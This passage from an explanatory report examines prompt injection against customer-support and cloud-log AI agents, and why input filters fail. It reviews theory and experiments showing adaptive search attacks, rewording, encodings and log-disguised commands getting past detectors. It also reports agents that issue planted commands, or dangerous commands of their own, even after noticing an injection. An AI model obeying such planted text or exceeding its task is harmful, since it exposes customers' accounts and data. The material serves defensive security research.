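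| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
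| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts greatly increase the attacker's chance of success in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, probably because the scenarios aren't equally vulnerable. Some attacks succeed within a few attempts and others never do, so later attempts are mostly made on the harder scenarios. With Opus 4.5, all hundred attempts failed 37% of the time.

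*DUMA-Bench* shows the same pattern when researchers rerun a task. In the smaller set of runs on the support tasks, the agent failed about 9% of single runs. It failed at least once in five runs about 21% of the time, compared with the 37% expected if the runs were independent.

The average rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a single shop. An attacker may send hundreds of tickets without success if the shop's model, prompt and tools resist the attack, or may succeed within the first few if they don't. The shop can learn something about its own risk by attacking its agent, although it can't try every wording.

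Extra safeguards reduced the effect of repetition in the Opus 4.6 test, but 57.1% of attacks had still succeeded by the 200th attempt. The shop could also limit how many tickets one sender may open, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts.

An attacker with no particular target can avoid repeated attempts on the same shop by sending one ticket to each of many shops. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, a thousand planted tickets would produce about two successful attacks on average, provided the shops' agents had the necessary tools and permissions. The attacker might succeed more often by buying access to the same model, testing different wordings on his own copy of a support agent, and sending only the most effective one.

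## Theory: what a filter on incoming text cannot know

Newer models obey planted text much less often than older ones, and input filters may improve in the same way. But three separate arguments suggest that even a very good filter couldn't make it safe for the shop to leave the debug query and the password reset connected to its agent. They concern how language models process text, which facts a ticket leaves out, and how much computation a filter can use. Each depends on assumptions and proves less than its supporters sometimes claim.

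### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison had hoped for a remedy like the parameterised query, which largely prevents SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the value: `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`. The database parses the command, and the program sends the order number separately. The database only compares that value with the `id` column, so a customer who typed a command instead of a number gets no matching order. The programmer doesn't have to recognise hostile input or predict its wording.

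A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. Software joins the system prompt, the clerk's task and the ticket into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. His article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025, lists the usual remedies: detecting attacks, training models to put instructions ahead of data, and marking which text is data. He thinks they all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

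He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, as capabilities would have repaired Hardy's compiler, but he argues that no repair removes the risk from a language model. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to constrain the model's actions with ordinary software. He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He writes that a language model may be wrong for the job if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

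This is an expert's judgement, and he words it as a strong likelihood. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove something similar. They imagine an observer who receives only the model's internal representation of some text and must guess whether it came from the developer or an outsider. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

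error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of representation differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so the observer can be right every time only if there is no overlap at all.

Between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model family. But a model combines each token with its surroundings, and the paper assumes, without proving it, that the resulting representations also overlap. The supporting measurement comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its representations of system prompts and users' messages differed more in the middle layers than at the start, then became somewhat more alike towards the output.

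The proof also relies on the limits of training. An attacker can reword a message in a practically unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on other wordings. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove the paper's conclusion that the protection must fail on some wording. A model may respond correctly to wordings that weren't in its training, even though nobody can certify in advance that it will. In the paper's tests, two small models refused the harmful requests in all five kinds of attack.

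Developers reply that they can train models to keep instructions and data apart, and *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises several methods. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text. With structured queries, special separators are reserved for the developer, and the model is trained to follow instructions only from the developer's part of the prompt. Instructional segment embeddings add a privilege level to the numbers that represent each token. The embeddings are closer to a parameterised query than written markers are, because an outsider can't forge a privilege level by typing it into a ticket.

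Even an unforgeable label only records where the text came from. In a database, ordinary code keeps a value from being run as a command, but how much a label affects a model's next token depends on training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

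The reply is still good in practice, because few of OpenAI's automated attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. It answers the claim that models can't learn the distinction at all. But it doesn't provide a guarantee, and OpenAI doesn't claim one. Fortune (2025) reports that the company wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool may run. So even if their theorem is sound, it doesn't apply to a call check, a rule that ordinary software enforces on each proposed tool call.

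### The fact that the text leaves out

Even if a future model separated instructions from data perfectly, a support agent would still have to act on customers' requests in tickets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 78 papers and found that many defences and tests overlook tasks in which an agent is supposed to base its actions on what it reads. A defence can do well on a test that leaves out these tasks by suppressing outside content, but a support agent that ignored its tickets could not do its job.

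A ticket reads "Please reset the password on this account." The agent should help if the account's owner wrote it, but the same words from anyone else are an attempted theft. No filter, however capable, can distinguish the two cases if it receives only those words. The Instagram thieves exploited this kind of ambiguity with polite, ordinary requests.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, build their definitions on this point. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, which includes who has logged in, what task that person set and who may access which data. An instruction to delete a particular file can be housekeeping or sabotage, depending on who gave it. Under their definition, indirect injection requires both an instruction from an unauthenticated source and a resulting action that doesn't serve the user's task.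 If a cooking assistant follows a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, the source is unauthenticated but the action serves the user's task, so it isn't an attack.

The definition works well for the late parcel, since a debug query doesn't help anyone find a parcel. It is harder to apply to an impostor who openly asks for a password reset, because a reset can be a proper way to handle a ticket. The impostor's request may not count as injection under the definition, but it still harms the account's owner.

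Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turn the missing fact into a short proof. Imagine two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information, including the ticket, the account's history and the result of every check it can make. In one, the owner sent the ticket, and in the other, a thief did. Because the information is identical, the agent must reset the password with the same probability, *p*, in both. The two possible errors are therefore

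chance of helping the thief + chance of refusing the owner = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If the agent grants one such request in ten, a thief succeeds 10% of the time and an owner is refused 90% of the time. A more intelligent model can't avoid this tradeoff, because it has no further evidence to use. The proof covers the whole agent, and a filter that receives only the ticket has even less information.

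The sum gives both errors equal weight, but one may be more common or more harmful than the other, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the shop should refuse the message. If a thousand owners send it for every thief, refusing it would turn away a thousand owners to stop one theft. The shop might still choose to refuse if a stolen account could ruin its owner.

As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge, the proof also doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in any particular system. A reliable check can remove the ambiguity. If the shop sends a code to the address on file and the customer enters it, the owner's case and the thief's are no longer identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that agents working alone will increasingly meet claims they can't verify. That is plausible for an assistant that reads about a department head's approval in an email, but a shop deciding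 who may reset a password has more control over what it can verify.

Their experiments also bear on the reply about training. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act or merely invited a reply. Given only the text, two existing classifiers were about as accurate as guessing at telling the versions apart. The researchers then gave the emails to an agent whose user had asked only for a summary, so the agent shouldn't have sent anything.

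| Model | Sent an email after a claim of permission | Sent an email after a mere invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection | 88.2% | 85.1% |

SecAlign's training had made it worse at this task. The training wasn't useless, since both models ignored the planted instructions in a separate set of emails written for a public injection contest. But resisting suspicious text is a different skill from judging whose permission counts. SecAlign was almost as likely to send an email when the text merely invited it to as when the text falsely claimed permission, so false claims explain little of the increase. The result also comes from one model in an older family, so it doesn't show that all such training has this effect.

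Obeying outside text doesn't always do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction makes the agent send the calendar to someone who hasn't requested a meeting. The agent has exceeded its task, but on the paper's definition it has leaked nothing, because that person could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the text also makes the agent include a private reset code, the agent has leaked the code, because it has access to the code for another task but isn't authorised to put it in a reply.

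For the shop, the argument from missing authority is strongest for requests that both honest and hostile customers make, such as password resets and order lookups. It is weaker for the debug query, because no ordinary customer needs one, and a good filter could in principle flag any ticket that asks for it. Current filters may miss even these tickets. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors gave scores near zero to planted instructions with harmless-sounding wording, because they reacted to harmful content and not to the presence of an instruction.

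The shop could give the filter more information, such as the sender's verified identity and a list of the accounts he owns. But then ordinary software could compare the two without interpreting the ticket. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar case. It compares screening for well-developed attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It also compares the agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so software limits how much he can refund to each one.

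Some researchers write the missing fact into their tests. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) specifies in every user request who has authority over the decision, because an agent might otherwise have no way to verify it. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out cases where nobody has told the agent whose word to accept, and such cases are common in a support queue.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that filtering text without limiting the agent's authority treats only the symptom, and that limiting authority without considering how outside text influences the agent addresses only part of the cause. The second point matters to the shop because a clerk's agent may legitimately have the right to reset any password, so a rule that checks only the clerk's rights would approve the thief's request.

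### A filter weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on filters that applies even if the text contains everything needed to judge it. They show that for any source of sufficiently varied, harmless prompts, there is some language model and some way of writing hostile prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the hostile prompts from the harmless ones.

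The theorem assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model, which is realistic because companies want screening to be cheap. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The harmless prompts must also vary a great deal, because the attacker hides a message in the choice of words. Free-text tickets allow plenty of variation. A form with a few menus and an order-number box would allow very little, but it would also prevent customers from explaining unusual problems.

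The remaining assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the proposal the paper uses, the solver must square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two large primes. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do all the squaring, but nobody has proved it.

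In the proof, the attacker encrypts his instructions with the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like random digits, and he uses them to choose between possible words as he composes an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instructions and follows them. The filter would have to solve the puzzle too, and it doesn't have time.

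The proof constructs this model specially, with a procedure for recovering and decrypting hidden messages. The theorem gives no reason to think that the model behind the shop's agent has such a procedure. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but still describe filtering without access to a model's internals as impossible in principle. The theorem supports this only in the sense that no filtering method can work for every possible model. It gives no failure rate for a deployed filter, which could stop half of all real attacks or 99.9% of them without contradicting the proof.

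They defend the relevance of such results by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts, which cost more than $60 million. That history is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't make this attack likely.

The paper also extends the result to more powerful filters, but only if the model and the attacker cooperate, either by sharing a secret or through a public key that belongs to the model. A company might worry about such cooperation if it suspected someone of tampering with its model. A further theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It depends on a hidden watermark that survives the rewriting, and the paper notes that fully provable watermarks of this kind are beyond current techniques.

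A more familiar problem arises when a model can interpret text that its filter can't. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that put instructions into encodings or file layouts that get past text filters but that the model can still interpret. These attacks show why a filter that uses little compute is likely to miss instructions that a capable model can follow. They don't show that filtering is impossible, because an engineer can add a decoder for each known encoding.

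The paper also has a result about filtering a model's output, but according to the paper it matters only when harm is hard to judge. If harm is easy to recognise, a filter on outputs is easy to build. Comparing the address in a password-reset call with the address on file takes almost no computing, so the theorem gives the shop no reason to doubt that check.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

A filter with a known error rate can still be hard to use, because attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose the shop receives 100,000 tickets, 10 of them hostile, and its filter catches 95% of hostile tickets and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

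| | Hostile | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets received | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | About 1,000 |
| Let through | 0.5 | About 98,990 |

The filter raises about 1,000 false alarms for 9.5 true ones, so fewer than one flagged ticket in a hundred is an attack. A clerk who spends two minutes on each flagged ticket needs about 34 hours to review them all. If the shop blocks flagged tickets automatically, about 1,000 honest customers get no answer. Catching every attack instead of 95% would barely change the proportion. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one honest ticket in 10,500.

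The 1% false-alarm rate may be too low. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless web pages when used as a detector. Some systems send suspicious text to a slower second check, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026) point out in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that every false alarm still has a downside.

### Repeated tries against a filter

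The same invented filter misses 5% of hostile tickets. By the earlier formula, an attacker who makes 20 independent tries has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past it. For the attack to succeed, the model must still follow the text and the tools must still permit the call.

Real tries are rarely independent, so the actual chance can be much higher or lower than 64%. The table keeps the first try's chance at 5% and varies how the other tries relate to it.

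| How the 20 tries are related | Chance that at least one gets past |
|---|---|
| Exact copies, and the filter always treats the same text alike | 5% |
| All in one style, chosen from ten; the filter always catches nine styles and misses half of the attempts in the tenth | About 10% |
| Independent | About 64% |
| Each failure helps the attacker, so his chance rises by one percentage point per try | About 96% |

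An attacker who only changes a few words may stay within a style that the filter always catches. One who switches to a new style at random each time gets back to 64% against the same filter. He does better still if he can learn from his failures, for example when the agent's reply reveals whether his ticket got through. The shop could limit what he learns by giving every flagged ticket the same reply, but an attacker with a copy of the filter could practise on that instead.

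A second filter helps the shop only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If each filter misses 5% of malicious tickets, the pair misses 0.25% when their errors are independent, but 5% when they miss the same tickets. *BrowseSafe++* found that a model could miss an attack in one version of a page and detect it in another, so checking a ticket in several formats might help. But flagging every ticket that either filter flags could nearly double the false alarms.

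Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. David C expects that most attackers will need to refine their attacks, and he recommends logging enough to notice failed tool calls early. Flagged tickets could provide a similar warning, but an attacker's 19 tickets would be hard to spot among 1,000 false alarms unless they shared a sender, a target account or some wording.

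## Experiments on input filters

Researchers have measured how often several real filters fail, first against fixed lists of attacks and later against attackers who could revise their text after each failure. The two kinds of test give very different results. For example, PIGuard stopped every attack from a standard list, but an automated attacker that kept trying got past it in 71% of cases.

### Five kinds of filter

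A filter for the shop's agent would run at step 3 of the trace, after the software fetches ticket 5512 and before the text enters the model's context. It would have to run again at steps 5 and 7, because an order record or a database row can also contain text that a stranger wrote.

| Kind of filter | What it does with the ticket | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Searches for set phrases and blocks the ticket if it finds one | An honest customer waits for a clerk or gets no answer |
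| Small classifier | Scores the text and blocks it above a threshold | The same |
| Second language model as judge | Decides whether the text contains an injection | The same, on top of an extra model call for every ticket |
| Removal or rewriting | Deletes suspect passages and passes on the rest | The agent may never receive a sentence it needed |
| Markers and warnings | Leaves the text in place but labels it as data | Nothing gets blocked, but the model may disregard an honest request |

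Keyword rules are fast, and an engineer can read them. But an attacker can evade them by rewording the planted text, and an honest customer can trigger one by writing "please ignore my previous message, the parcel has arrived".

Developers train a small classifier on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. One version of PromptGuard, a free classifier from Meta, has only 86 million parameters, so screening every ticket takes little compute. The company using the filter sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any ticket that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more tickets from honest customers.

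A larger language model can interpret wordings that a small classifier was not trained on. PromptArmor uses one to find injections in tool results, then deletes them. But this model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead both it and the agent.

Filters that delete a passage may be less disruptive than filters that block a whole ticket, but only 6 of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed work on single passages or words. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes how to train one. The researchers inserted attacks into clean text, at the beginning in 20% of cases, at the end in another 20% and at a random point in the rest. They then trained a small Llama model to reproduce the text without the attack, and to repeat clean text unchanged.

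DataFilter is instructed to remove commands, requests, imperative sentences and questions from the data. That may suit an agent summarising a web page, but a support ticket consists largely of requests and questions. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower filter that works word by word and removes only instructions addressed to AI systems. It would probably leave a customer's request for a new delivery address in place, along with an impostor's polite request for a password reset.

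Markers and warnings are filters only in a loose sense, since they don't remove any text. Besides spotlighting, this group includes prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still acts on it.

### Results on fixed tests

Some of the best results come from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at universities and at ServiceNow, the support-software company. They put a simple filter, the Sanitizer, between an agent and its tools. This language model receives the user's task and each tool result, then rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. The Sanitizer can be as capable as the agent's own model, so the main theorem by Ball and colleagues doesn't cover it.

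The table shows their results for a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's fixed attack templates.

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% |
| Spotlighting | 42% | 72% |
| User's request repeated | 28% | 86% |
| Small classifier | 8% | 41% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74% |

The classifier stopped most attacks but also halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which the researchers added data-theft attacks, it stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 52% to 7%. The Sanitizer also stopped every attack on τ-bench, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than without a filter.

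The researchers report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and raised no false alarms. They also examined nine AgentDojo tasks on which the agent did worse with the Sanitizer. They blamed the agent in seven, but in the other two the Sanitizer had deleted content the agent needed, which is effectively a false alarm even if the scoring doesn't count it as one.

The same paper tests a second filter, the Minimizer, which strips unnecessary private data from the arguments of outgoing tool calls. In the shop, it might remove the database rows from a reply about a late parcel. When used alone, it reduced the attack success rate to 18%, mostly by preventing data theft. Using it with the Sanitizer did not improve security further and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed to 58%.

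The paper's summary claims "perfect security" on four benchmarks, but 16% of attacks still succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. The researchers say that many of these attacks use harmless tools, so there was no reason for the Sanitizer to remove them. Das and colleagues report that CommandSans reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without making the agent less useful.

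Bhagwatkar and colleagues found serious faults in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a filter fell from about 74% to 9%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. In AgentDojo, some attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attack. The researchers concluded that most of the attacks in these benchmarks were too weak to show which filters are better.

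### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three defences change the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are detectors, and two hide a secret signal that an injection is supposed to disturb. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

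All the automated attacks repeat a cycle in which software proposes some text, tries it on the protected system, scores the result and uses the score to write a better version. Against the detectors, the team used a search method in which one language model writes variations and another rates how close each attempt came. The software keeps the most promising versions and tries again, up to 800 times per case. It also receives the detector's verdict and confidence score, so it can learn which changes make the text look less suspicious.

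The table shows results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
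| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

The last column shows how false alarms affect the agent's ability to complete tasks. It isn't a false-positive rate, because one wrongly blocked result can ruin a task that involves several. With PIGuard or Protect AI, the agent completed barely half as many tasks as it did with no detector. Protect AI also wrongly flagged some of the secrets in the test data as attacks and removed them. PromptGuard rarely interfered with tasks, but it stopped few attacks of either kind.

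A person reading the attacks would often have trouble spotting them too. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. They argue that a detector couldn't flag such text without raising many more false alarms. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

The team then ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for a simulated tool result and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They weren't told which defence was running, if any. Both people and the search software attacked 29 of the same cases. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

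Most individual submissions failed, but the detectors don't seem to have been the reason. Attacks on five of six models had a higher success rate per submission with PromptGuard than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without it and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how much practice they had. Still, the contest provides no sign that PromptGuard made attacks harder.

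These conditions favour the attacker. A stranger who sends tickets to the shop can't watch the agent's reasoning or read the filter's confidence score, and he may not get 800 tries. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample resources to test whether each defence could be broken, which is the usual standard in computer security. Their percentages therefore estimate how often a determined attacker eventually gets through, which is much higher than the chance that one planted ticket will work. However, a serious attacker can recreate some of these conditions by downloading PromptGuard or Protect AI's detector and practising on his own copy.

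### Why fixed tests overstate protection

A fixed test uses attacks written before the filter existed, and the filter's developers often trained it on similar ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that most filters check whether text resembles known injections, while the company needs to know whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. An attacker can keep the same goal and reword the text until it no longer resembles a known injection. For example, a classifier that has learned to look for commands may pass text that presents the same action as a routine fact.

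Low attack success rates on a fixed test can also come from the model rather than the filter. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no filter at all, so almost any filter would look excellent on that agent. The fixed attack was similarly misleading in Nasr and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 Mini. It never succeeded, with or without a detector, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases without one.

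*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that the leading models have saturated the fixed tests since autumn 2025. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 14 used automated optimisation. But they found that developers of defences still test mainly against hand-written templates, and they say this creates a "false sense of security".

### Tests and defences since then

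Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with software that simulated an attacker more like the one who writes to the shop. This attacker knows that filters exist but not which one the agent uses, if any. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded and gets six rounds of revision. The text must also work across several user requests, because a real attacker doesn't know what the user will ask.

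Even this limited adaptive attack succeeded much more often than the fixed one. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, the success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% with Protect AI's detector, and from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter. Without a filter, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so all three filters still gave some protection. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector again disrupted ordinary work, cutting the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

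On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Nasr and colleagues reported 71% on a different Gemini model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, differences in the amount of feedback and the number of tries probably explain much of the gap.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave open. In some, the user specifies the action and every detail, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. In others, the user specifies the action but leaves the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. In the most open tasks, even the action comes from outside text, as when a user tells the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones.

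"Handle ticket 5512" is one of the most open-ended requests, because the clerk hasn't said what to do and the agent has to find out from the customer. The attacker's text doesn't need to sound like an instruction to the model, since it can look like one more thing the customer needs. The Sanitizer would have a related problem in the shop, because it compares each tool result with the user's task, and this task gives almost no indication of what belongs in the ticket.

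Bhagwatkar and colleagues had already tested the Sanitizer against stronger attacks in AgentDojo's office chat simulation. They started with an existing attack, then used templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information, and finally had a language model that knew about the defence revise its attack text ten times. Attacks eventually succeeded in 30.0% of cases against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. The researchers think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole tool result and explains what it removes, so it depends less on spotting particular phrases. Its 30.0% is respectable against an informed attacker, but far above the 0% on the fixed test.

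He et al. compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences, using a small Qwen model. Counting only the most successful attack of each kind against each defence, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because the model was vulnerable to them. That choice could account for some of the increase.

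They also propose their own defence, RETA, which they say survives adaptive attacks. It trains the agent's model to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's task. The training examples come from an attacking model that is rewarded both for successful attacks and for new kinds of attack. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

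RETA changes the model instead of filtering its input, so its results support better training rather than better filters. It checks whether an action follows from the user's request, which is more useful than filtering here because a debug query plainly has nothing to do with a late parcel. But RETA's developers ran the tests themselves, and several defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests. Someone else would need to attack RETA before the shop could rely on these figures.

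*RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, is more cautious and claims protection only against fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack, but the attacking software never got enough feedback to improve. The paper doesn't count this as a success, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". That is correct, since an attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attacking software isn't working well.

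### Planted text in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the shop's debug query. It tested agents and commercial filters on the same planted text. The agents read logs from cloud services to find and fix faults. A stranger can often get text into such a log without special access. If he types something into a web form that causes an error, the software may include his text in the error message, which an engineer's agent then reads while investigating.

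Shah wrote 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and build records on Amazon's cloud. The attacks were meant to make the agent grant extra permissions, send out data, change settings or run an outsider's code. The agent could read the logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they ran. Shah ran each attack five times on each of eight models and counted it as successful if the first dangerous command the agent issued exactly matched the planted one.

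| Model | Issued the planted command when told to investigate and fix |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |

When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes, the rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and below 2% for every other model. The prompt instruction was very effective against these attacks, although the software didn't enforce it. The shop couldn't give its agent exactly the same instruction, because the agent has to act on tickets.

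He then ran the planted text through the filters. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Protect AI's classifier each detected 1 of the 32 attacks, and Protect AI's classifier also flagged one of the harmless controls. Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's filter for its Bedrock service doesn't inspect tool results, so it wouldn't protect an agent that fetches its tickets with a tool.

The filters detected the same attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. He suggests that the timestamps, service names and error messages made the planted commands look like ordinary maintenance notes. The attack that Azure caught was one of the obvious ones, which openly claimed to override the system. Disguised attacks cited made-up company procedures. A planted ticket is similarly disguised, since most of its text is a real complaint with a real order number.

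Shah wrote these attacks by hand and didn't adapt them to the filters or revise them after a failure, so the low detection rates don't depend on a persistent attacker. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo may be easier to recognise than text written to fit its surroundings.

The agents sometimes recognised an attack and still did something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the injection in 115 of 160 runs and never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands of its own in 31 runs. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had let it run. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of runs on the harmless controls, so attacks did not cause all of its dangerous commands.

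Shah worked alone and wrote all 32 attacks himself, so they aren't a random sample of what criminals would send. He identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, a method he calls brittle. His agents could also issue almost any command, unlike many agents in real use. The results are strong evidence that these filters can miss plausible text in a log, but a poor estimate of how much they would miss in a support queue. Shah reported the gap in Model Armor to Google, which replied that ways around its AI safety filters fall outside its reward programme for security flaws.

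### Raising the attacker's cost

Supporters of filters reply that even an imperfect filter is worth having because it stops crude attempts and makes others harder. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, describing detectors as one limited layer of a broader defence that is easy to install and useful against unsophisticated attacks.

There is some evidence that filters stop crude attempts. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Sanitizer did the same on GPT-4o. Much of the attack text that Forcepoint found on live websites was at least as crude as the fixed attack's templates, so a good filter would probably catch a fair amount of it. But some filters make little difference. On an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time without a detector, 35% with PromptGuard, 33% with Model Armor and 31% with Protect AI. Only PIGuard reduced the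 rate substantially, to 1%, and it also stopped the agent from completing almost half of its ordinary tasks.

Filters also increase the number of tries an attacker needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 without a detector to 46 with PIGuard. This understates the effect, because the median leaves out cases in which the search never succeeded. Having to send 46 tickets might deter a casual attacker, and it gives the shop more chances to notice the attack, but it would hardly deter a thief who expects to get the customer database.

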